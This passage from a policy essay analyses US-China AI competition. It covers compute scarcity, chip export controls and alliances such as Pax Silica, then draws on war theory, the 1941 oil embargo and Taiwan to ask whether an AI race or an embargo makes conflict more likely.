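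Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, makes the opposite complaint, that slowing down would be self-sabotage. He sees two ways to win, which are to reach superintelligence first or to produce the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. China already leads in the second, he argues, with three billion downloads of the Chinese model Qwen in six months. Requiring a model to have an owner who can withdraw it would rule out American open-weight models altogether, because nobody can recall a file that others have copied. This is a real problem for powerful open-weight models but matters less for weaker ones, since Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

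Amodei argues that the United States can slow down without losing if it keeps its lead. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and there are other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose, including the Chip Security Act. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a scenario on the forum LessWrong, similarly interprets Anthropic's own safety policy as requiring the company to delay a dangerous model until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or until its lead runs out. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves much like this, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

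The lead over China may be too short for the alignment work needed. Amodei writes in his first essay that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but his own estimate of the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In Gan's model, a common rule that may delay AI by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. The unrestricted rule lowers it to 5.8% but takes 51 extra months. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so he wants American developers to pause and the government to seek a deal with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait almost worthless, comparing it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

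Amodei links a slower pace closely to export controls because he needs either a longer lead over China, such as the 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, or a slowdown by China too. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make Beijing less willing to agree to slow down.

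## How other states respond to scarce compute

American chip controls target China, but they also affect how many chips Malaysia, India or Poland can buy. Two-player race models leave these countries out, but their reasoning can be extended to them. If AI competition is an arms race, a third country should join the side that protects it from the other, even on poor commercial terms, and stop supplying the opponent. If compute is a scarce resource, a country should stockpile chips when it expects a cut-off, do business with both sides for as long as it can, and offer whatever it has plenty of in exchange for access to compute.

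The arms-race and compute-scarcity models both predict that many governments will sign agreements with Washington, because American firms design nearly all the best chips. A better test of the models is how governments act when taking sides would lose them business.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

According to Epoch AI, about 18% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up outside the United States and China. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, cites figures from 2025 that put other countries' share at only about 10%, half of it in the European Union.

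According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford University found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), 132 of which had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the equipment to train models. The Decoder reports that American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

| Measure | United States | China | Others |
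|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Performance of AI clusters, by location (Späth) | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Cloud regions with AI chips, by operator's home (The Decoder) | 66% | 30% | 5% |

China's share looks largest in the last row partly because each site counts equally, whatever its size. The count also covers only nine cloud providers and leaves out private and government clusters. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) regard the figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because outsiders can verify little.

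Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location, and is becoming more so. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, suggests in TechRepublic's *Global Divide* that compute producers could gain outsized influence, as oil producers have. But oil states usually control their wells, whereas many countries with AI data centres host foreign-owned chips. The foreign owner can cut off users, although the host can also shut down the chips by cutting off their electricity.

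### The AI Diffusion Framework

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to settle most countries' access to chips with a single rule. The AI Diffusion Framework divided the world into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national cap |
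| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the UAE | Capped |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Barred |

The default cap for a tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100s, roughly as many chips as DeepSeek alone reportedly had. Companies that met American security standards could exceed the cap. A cloud company with the broadest approval had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI compute in tier 1 and no more than 7% in any one tier 2 country.

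SemiAnalysis pointed out that most existing and planned capacity was already in tier 1, so the caps might barely reduce total chip sales. The caps would have hurt local operators in places such as Johor in southern Malaysia and helped American cloud companies with sites abroad.

Poland, a NATO member, was in tier 2, so the tiers did not simply follow alliances. Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, thought it naive to expect tier 2 countries to accept permanent dependence. Harithas expected them to try to get into tier 1 or drift towards China, and thought some might form their own bloc. Harithas also warned that the caps could encourage an alternative set of AI technologies, built on open-source work and led by China.

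Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration announced two days earlier that it was dropping the framework, so it is unknown which of these reactions the framework would have produced.

### Bilateral deals and Pax Silica

CNAS notes that on 15 May, the day the caps would have taken effect, the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The agreement for up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year would give the UAE at least ten times as much computing power in one year as the default cap would have allowed in three years.

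According to Digital Policy Alert, the United States launched Pax Silica, a supply-chain group, at a summit on 12 December 2025, and ten more countries signed its declaration on 25 June 2026. Its organiser is Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state who had earlier defended the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners that can compete with China in the supply chains behind AI.

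Ten governments, including India, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE, signed a further declaration in San Francisco on 15 November. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups and refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers without naming China. The State Department has announced a $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or officials had spent. Even the full amount would be small compared with the more than $16 billion Japan has put into a single chipmaking start-up, Rapidus.

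### The UAE: chips for energy and capital

The UAE has money and electricity, and American developers need both. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus would draw more than two and a half times as much power as OpenAI's whole fleet did at the end of 2025. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, adding 500,000 chips a year would fill the campus in five years.

Späth puts the AI-related commitments that Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar made in May 2025 at around $2 trillion, but that figure probably includes a great deal besides AI. Saudi Arabia's whole pledge was $600 billion, and CNAS counts a little over $80 billion of AI investment in the Saudi deal.

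The UAE has bought access without gaining much control. American cloud companies are to operate on the campus, and the American rule of November 2026 restores licence requirements for groups of countries that include the Gulf monarchies, as Morrison Foerster's guide explains. CNAS, however, worries that Gulf states with capital, ready energy and few permitting obstacles could overtake the United States in compute, and wants safeguards to prevent this. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* argues that democracies have the energy and capital to win the competition for data centres themselves, and models how taxes, costs and building times affect where companies build.

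The Gulf states' location is also a weakness. After war broke out with Iran in 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the worldwide build-up.

### Malaysia: serving both sides

Before the framework, Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026, according to CSIS. Its operators could buy American chips and legally rent them to Chinese companies.

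Importers in Malaysia behaved much as the scarcity view predicts. Tom's Hardware reported a 366% surge in chip shipments to the country ahead of the May 2025 deadline, and suggested that Asian companies, including Chinese ones, might be stockpiling there. Shipments had also surged in December 2023, shortly after Washington tightened its rules. The 2025 surge is weaker evidence of hoarding because buyers also expected new American tariffs.

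Some restricted chips have reached China through other countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, identified shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million in total. That total is certainly too low, because C4ADS examined six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. But the two figures differ by a factor of more than 200, so the true amount is very uncertain.

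The November rule on remote access has made this position much harder to keep. Because the rule exempts American companies, Malaysian landlords have a strong reason to replace Chinese tenants with American ones.

Singapore's experience suggests that joining Washington's group would not have exempted Malaysia from the chip licence requirement. Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration on the day BIS released the rule, which requires licences for chips going to Singapore as well as Malaysia.

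### Europe and the attraction of open models

The European Union wants its own compute and plans to at least triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It has committed €20 billion to large AI sites that it calls gigafactories, though Späth reports repeated delays. To triple in that time, capacity must grow 17% to 25% a year. World capacity should grow about 19% a year, doubling between 2026 and 2030, so Europe would do little more than keep its present share.

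Europe has also stayed close to the United States. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to its technological sovereignty. The announcement came shortly after the Commission adopted measures to strengthen European chip supplies. It would make sense for a government that expects shortages to both work with the United States and strengthen its own supply.

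A European frontier model may be more feasible than these figures suggest. Suppose Europe gave all its compute to one developer, while five American developers split American compute equally. Based on the 2025 shares, each American developer would have three times as much compute as the European one, which would lag by about four months if effective compute grew 24-fold a year. Europe could hardly pool its compute like this, because American cloud companies dominate its market. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which Europeans can download for free, are also four months behind the best closed ones, so the main benefit of a European model would be independence.

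Späth bases a strategy for smaller powers on what the paper calls a rubber-band dynamic, in which leading companies open a gap through heavy investment and open models close it within three to six months, partly through distillation. A government can adapt an open model to its own language and needs for far less than it would cost to train a new one. Späth thinks almost no state could plausibly control every stage of AI, and recommends "managed dependency", in which a government chooses whom to rely on and bargains over the terms.

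This is good advice for a tax office or a hospital, but a three-month lag could matter in defending against cyberattacks. The best open models are also Chinese, and Beijing's draft export controls would let officials block future releases. If they did, a country would keep the copies it already had and fall behind gradually, which is much less serious than losing rented chips overnight. It would still need chips to run those copies. Späth cites a forecast that running models will overtake training as the main source of data-centre demand by 2030. If so, open models would do less to relieve scarcity.

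Späth thinks that for the United States and China, by contrast, AI is a race that the first to finish wins. The rubber-band dynamic counts against this view. This kind of catching up is why Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race.

### Why governments take sides

Compute scarcity explains these countries' behavior better than an arms race does. The UAE traded energy and capital for chips, Malaysia served both the United States and China until the US government intervened, and Europe is building its own computing capacity while relying on American suppliers.

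The growth of Pax Silica gives some support to the arms-race prediction of alignment. Signatures from Japan, Britain and Australia are weak evidence, since all three were American allies long before anyone competed over AI. India is a more interesting case. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts that Washington left India out at first, which caused concern there about a missed chance to shape chip supply chains, and that India joined soon after the American ambassador promised an invitation in January 2026. India, Singapore and the UAE, which were all in tier 2, have joined Washington's group instead of forming the rival bloc that Harithas thought possible. They had much to gain by joining, because the United States controls the chips they want.

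Rivalry with China explains the US side of these bargains much better than scarcity does. A seller concerned only with scarcity would supply whoever paid most, but the United States restricts sales even to friendly countries because it fears that China will get the chips or access to them.

### Do the supplier states have leverage?

The scarcity view predicts that controlling a chokepoint gives a state bargaining power, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are the obvious places to test this. Export value is a poor guide to that power. The credit insurer Atradius ranks the Netherlands only eleventh among exporters of goods used for AI, although no chipmaker can replace the best machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

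All three have more leverage over China than over the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. It also estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. South Korean firms make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so South Korea's decision to supply or withhold it could matter to China as much as many American rules on finished chips.

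That leverage is harder to use against the United States. ASML's machines contain critical American components, and Späth describes how the United States obtained Dutch export restrictions by threatening to withhold those components. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its security. The restrictions are costly for ASML because China was its largest market in 2025. China's hold on rare earths has no comparable weakness, which helps explain why China could win a concession within weeks while the Netherlands gave way.

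Taiwan depends on American protection even more, but TSMC is so hard to replace that other governments pay it to build factories in their countries. The United States offered up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. Taiwan keeps its most advanced production at home, partly because China would lose more by attacking while the world depends on that production. Each advanced factory abroad would slightly weaken this deterrent, so Taiwan has reason to resist American pressure to move its best production.

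South Korea's position is strongest in the market, where a shortage of memory chips lets SK Hynix and Samsung charge high prices. Most of that money goes to the companies, and Seoul would have to threaten their sales to gain political influence from it. The three governments could demand more by acting together, but that would be a large risk because each relies on the United States for its defence.

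American allies can still refuse or delay when Washington asks them to follow its controls on chipmaking technology. In May 2026, American lawmakers proposed the MATCH Act, which would require allies to follow these controls. The proposal suggests that allies don't already do everything Washington asks.

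## Whether a race or an embargo makes war more likely

Competition over AI could lead to war in two ways. A state that expects to become much weaker than its rival may fight while it still has a good chance of winning. A state that depends on foreign chips may fight over the supply, or because it expects a rival to cut it off. An arms race mainly makes states fear decline, while an embargo can make them fear both decline and shortage.

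### Why a declining state might attack

War is destructive, so there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how a commitment problem may still keep two states from reaching one when the balance of power is shifting. The rising state can promise not to exploit its advantage later, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is stronger.

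Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. Permanent control is then worth 1,000 units. One of the states is declining. It has a 60% chance of winning a war now, but only a 30% chance from next year. A war would lower each side's payoff by 200 units.

| Declining state's choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 60% of 1,000, minus 200 | 400 |
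| Fight next year | 30% of 1,000, minus 200 | 100 |
| Keep the peace and get everything this year | 100, plus 90% of 100 | 190 |

Next year the rising state can demand so much that the declining state is left with only the 100 it could get by fighting then. Even if the rising state gives up everything this year, peace is worth only 190 to the declining state, while war now is worth 400, so the declining state attacks. Both states would do better with a permanent even split, which would give each of them 500. War gives the rising state only 200.

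In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ (delta) is the value of next year's benefits relative to this year's, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the disputed benefit. In the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side 0.02. A fall in the declining state's chance from 60% to about 53% would be enough to cause war. The model is this sensitive because the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its rival the bare minimum. The formula also stops working when war is very expensive. If war cost the declining state 500 units or more, it would accept its decline.

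In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects no invasion. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several kinds of war that Fearon treats separately.

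### An expected jump in AI capability

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's model to AI and sees a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. If American developers were about to reach it, China would be the declining state. Its leaders might expect the United States to demand much more over Taiwan or trade, even if they felt safe from invasion. Gradual progress would give them little reason to act in any particular year, but recursive self-improvement could produce the sudden shift in power that can lead to war in Fearon's model.

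Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a declining state would go to war. A nuclear war would be far worse for it than losing almost any dispute, so it should normally accept its decline. Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not eliminate a rival's AI programme. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. Fearon later argued that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, but this is reassuring only if the threatened government believes it.

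States can also go to war because they disagree about who is stronger. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army's quality, but explaining this to the Russians would have given away its plans. AI could produce similar errors because it is hard to count. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems.

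Fearon's model suggests that a rising state could reduce the risk of war by limiting its new strength or sharing it. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains for this reason. A state that leads in AI could similarly share access to its models or limit their military use, though a rival would have trouble checking that it had limited military use.

### Arms races and wars in the data

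Researchers have tested whether arms races lead to war by counting how many military disputes between states escalated. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found an extremely strong link. (This is the same Wallace whose definition Scharre applied to AI spending.) Paul Diehl found almost none in 1983, and Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, came out between them. The figures for Sample are from one of several tests, which used Diehl's measure of an arms race:

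| Study | Disputes during arms races that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's result depended heavily on the two world wars, because he counted each pair of enemies as a separate case. Critics also suspected that his index, which Diehl could not reproduce, counted one-sided build-ups as races. Sample found a positive link with every measure and set of disputes she tried, and leaving out the disputed world-war pairs made little difference.

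The evidence that arms races are correlated with war is stronger than the evidence that they cause it. States that expect a war buy weapons, so the hostility that leads to war may also cause the arms race. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Studies that look only at disputes also leave out any arms race that prevented a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by identifying arms races between rivals whether or not a dispute followed, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

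Arms races seem to be a warning sign of war and probably make it somewhat more likely, although about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race in Sample's test did not become wars. The finding applies only weakly to AI for now, because American and Chinese AI spending is mostly commercial. It would apply more strongly if both countries' military spending on AI began to rise steeply.

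### Scarcity and the fear of being cut off

In *Nations in Conflict* (1975), Nazli Choucri and Robert North explained how scarcity can lead to war through what they called lateral pressure. A country with a growing population and advancing technology needs more resources than its own territory supplies, so it expands abroad through trade, investment, bases or colonies, and eventually comes into conflict with other countries doing the same. They tested the theory on the European great powers between 1870 and 1914.

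AI developers' demand for compute has a similar effect. American and Chinese companies have both gone to Southeast Asia and the Gulf for data-centre sites and electricity. But they rent land and sign contracts, which is much less likely to start a war than seizing colonies.

Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory links the risk of war to how a state expects its trade to change. A country that trades little but expects to trade much more has a reason to keep the peace, while one that imports a great deal but expects to be cut off may decide to fight while it still has supplies. Its attempts to secure those supplies can alarm its trading partners, who then restrict trade further, in what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. His evidence also includes the late 1980s, when, as a Law & Liberty review of his book notes, the prospect of better trade made the Soviet Union more conciliatory.

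Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis or war between 1790 and 1991 and claimed support for his theory in 86.7% of the relevant cases. Benjamin Fordham objects that the selection includes only crises, wars and the years leading up to them (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*). It leaves out long periods of peace, such as British-American relations after 1896, so Copeland may underestimate how often trade prevents conflict. Fordham still agrees with Copeland that expectations about future trade matter.

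An embargo can also create a commitment problem. Rising states normally have reason to wait, because they expect to be stronger later. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) argues that a strong state may restrict a weaker one's growth, and that the weaker one may then prefer war. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke, 2014) also finds that a country catching up with the leader may strike first if it depends on strategic imports that the leader could blockade. China fits part of this description, since it has grown quickly and depends on foreign chip technology. Successful export controls would give it less reason to wait.

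### The American oil embargo of 1941

The standard example is Japan, which had been at war with China since 1937 and depended on the United States for most of its oil. In July 1941, France's Vichy government granted Japan military concessions in southern Indochina that amounted to an occupation. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission to pay for each shipment.

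At first the restrictions left room for some trade. United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil*, a news report of 1 August, described an order that stopped exports of motor fuel and aviation oil but allowed other petroleum products up to their usual pre-war quantities. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* (2013) recounts that Roosevelt meant to keep licensing some oil. Dean Acheson, who represented the State Department on the committee that controlled the frozen money, wanted a complete cut-off. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that Acheson could block payment even for approved shipments, and that his decisions turned the freeze into an almost total embargo.

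Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined the freeze, and Japan lost 88% of its imported oil. Its reserves would last about three years in peacetime and half as long in a war. According to Mises Daily, a publication of a libertarian institute, the American naval chief, Harold Stark, had warned that "if Japan's oil were shut off, she would go to war". In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began to seize South-East Asia, including the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

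The embargo gave Japanese leaders a deadline, because each month of waiting used up fuel their navy would need. But continuing to sell oil might not have kept the peace, since Japan was already using American oil to conquer its neighbours. Fordham also points out that assassinations and other pressures had helped bring uncompromising men to power in Tokyo, and that many of them expected to lose the war they chose. Different leaders might have withdrawn from China instead of going to war.

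One worrying similarity between the American chip controls and the oil embargo is that officials can turn a licence requirement into a ban without any leader announcing one. But China's existing chips keep working, so its leaders do not face a deadline comparable to the one the oil embargo created.

### How rarely states fight for oil

In *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars*, Meierding (2020) argues that states do not fight major wars to take oil. She examined 180 conflicts between 1912 and 2010 over territory that contained, or was thought to contain, oil or gas, and found none that was a major war fought mainly for oil. In about 20 cases, countries fought brief, mostly bloodless clashes over oil. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly for oil, but she argues that the main reason was Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States was trying to overthrow him.

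States rarely try to seize oil, because doing so isn't worth it. The attacker may wreck the wells during the invasion, must then control a hostile population, and can expect sanctions or military retaliation. Foreign companies whose money and skill the attacker needs may also stay away.

Meierding classifies Japan's seizure of the Dutch East Indies as an "oil campaign" within its existing war against China. Her account can be reconciled with Copeland's, since she denies that states start major wars out of greed for oil, while he argues that fear of losing supplies can push a state towards war. In 1941 that fear helped to spread a war that had begun for other reasons. States can also respond to such fear peacefully. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-4* describes Rosemary Kelanic's finding that great powers have protected themselves against oil coercion through self-sufficiency as well as through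 direct or indirect control of foreign supplies. China's chip programme is an example of self-sufficiency.

Meierding warns in *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book, that the belief in oil wars could be self-fulfilling. Governments that expect others to seize resources may restrict trade and hoard supplies, which leaves their rivals with fewer peaceful ways to get what they need.

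### Taiwan

Chips fit Meierding's argument about seizure even better than oil does. An army that captures an oilfield can repair the wells and pump, but a captured TSMC plant would soon stop working. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) explains that the plant needs Dutch lithography machines with German light sources and optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can reportedly also disable the most advanced machines remotely. China would therefore gain little computing power by conquering Taiwan unless the foreign suppliers agreed to keep the factories running.

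But China could also use force to deprive the United States of chips. Suppose that Taiwan makes 100 units of AI compute a year, of which American companies get 90 and Chinese companies 10. If a blockade stopped production, the United States would lose nine times as much compute as China. In Grieco's formula, the blockade's value to China would be −10 + 80*k*, where *k* is the weight China gives to relative gains. Counting only compute, the blockade would benefit China if *k* were above 0.125. If Chinese companies got 40 of the 100 units, *k* would have to be above 2. Chip controls therefore weaken one of China's reasons to leave Taiwan alone, and a race strengthens this effect by raising *k*.

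This calculation leaves out the cost of a war and China's need for other imported chips. Epoch AI estimates that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in chip supply, so a blockade would still hurt it badly. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is political and much older than the island's chip industry, so chips are more likely to affect the timing of a conflict than to cause one.

Pham and Scholten conclude that broad export controls are weakening a deterrent by pushing China to make everything itself. They want narrower controls with clear conditions for removing them. They also warn that the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it made all its advanced chips at home. Their argument assumes that the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who thought China likely to attack within two or three years might reasonably prefer controls that weaken its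 military now, since China cannot replace its foreign suppliers that quickly.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance. As Hatz explains, they adapt the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction and call their version "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this proposal, a state would not try to gain sole control of superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would have good reason to act, since they would be in danger whether the project succeeded or its builders lost control of it.

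The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a state values dominance at 100 units and would lose 50 if its attempt failed. The threat would deter it only if sabotage had at least a two-thirds chance of stopping the attempt. If rivals had a 50% chance of noticing the project in time and an 80% chance of stopping it once they noticed, their overall chance would be 40%, and the state would go ahead.

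Critics doubt that states could see enough of each other's progress. A new algorithm might matter more than a new building, and it wouldn't show up in satellite photographs. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise this problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and also question whether an attack would stop a project for long. The threshold for an attack would also be hard to set, because AI improves in many steps and a state could always argue that its latest model was ordinary commercial progress. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the plan needs an earlier and clearer limit. The most serious objection is that an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the war it was meant to prevent.

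*Superintelligence Strategy* addresses some of these problems by recommending that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and use AI-assisted inspections that reveal little about each side's secrets. Remote sites and clear warnings could limit escalation. Inspections would help each side see what the other is doing, but rivals would first have to agree to them and would still need a common threshold.

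Hatz describes another idea from nuclear strategy, a suggestion by Seth Baum and colleagues that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That idea works against the proposal, because the more credible the threat of retaliation, the less a state seeking dominance would fear sabotage.

### The three dangers of a race

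Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, starting a war or losing control of AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. If American talk and policy persuaded China to race, the United States could lose its lead.

A race could also lead to war by giving people less time to think. Rendall and colleagues fear that states might let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, particularly if they were falling behind. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) extend the worry to regional conflicts in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They argue that Cold War rivals avoided fighting each other over such conflicts partly because leaders had hours to decide and could deny involvement, and that autonomous weapons may take away both advantages.

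An AI race adds a new danger, that of losing control of the AI. A race leaves less time to align AI with human aims, draws researchers and money away from safety, and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. Hendrycks et al., quoted in Rendall et al., fear that officials would "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

Aschenbrenner concludes the opposite, that the United States should race so that it can use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this works only if China accepts defeat without attacking and the American government really uses its lead for safety. These objections are strong against a deliberate sprint but weaker against keeping a lead while going slowly.

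Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on safety, which could help even if arms control failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would know more about aligning it. Such research would be hard to arrange. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical contact and a lot of trust, since each side risks exposing its secrets.

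Advanced AI could also make peace more stable. Rendall and colleagues note that it might ease scarcity through economic growth, help monitor arms agreements and correct leaders' misjudgements. Some writers think it could let states make binding commitments, which would solve Fearon's commitment problem. If a rising state could guarantee an even split, a declining one would have no reason to attack. But both states would have to trust the system enforcing the guarantee, and it would have to be in place before the balance of power shifted.
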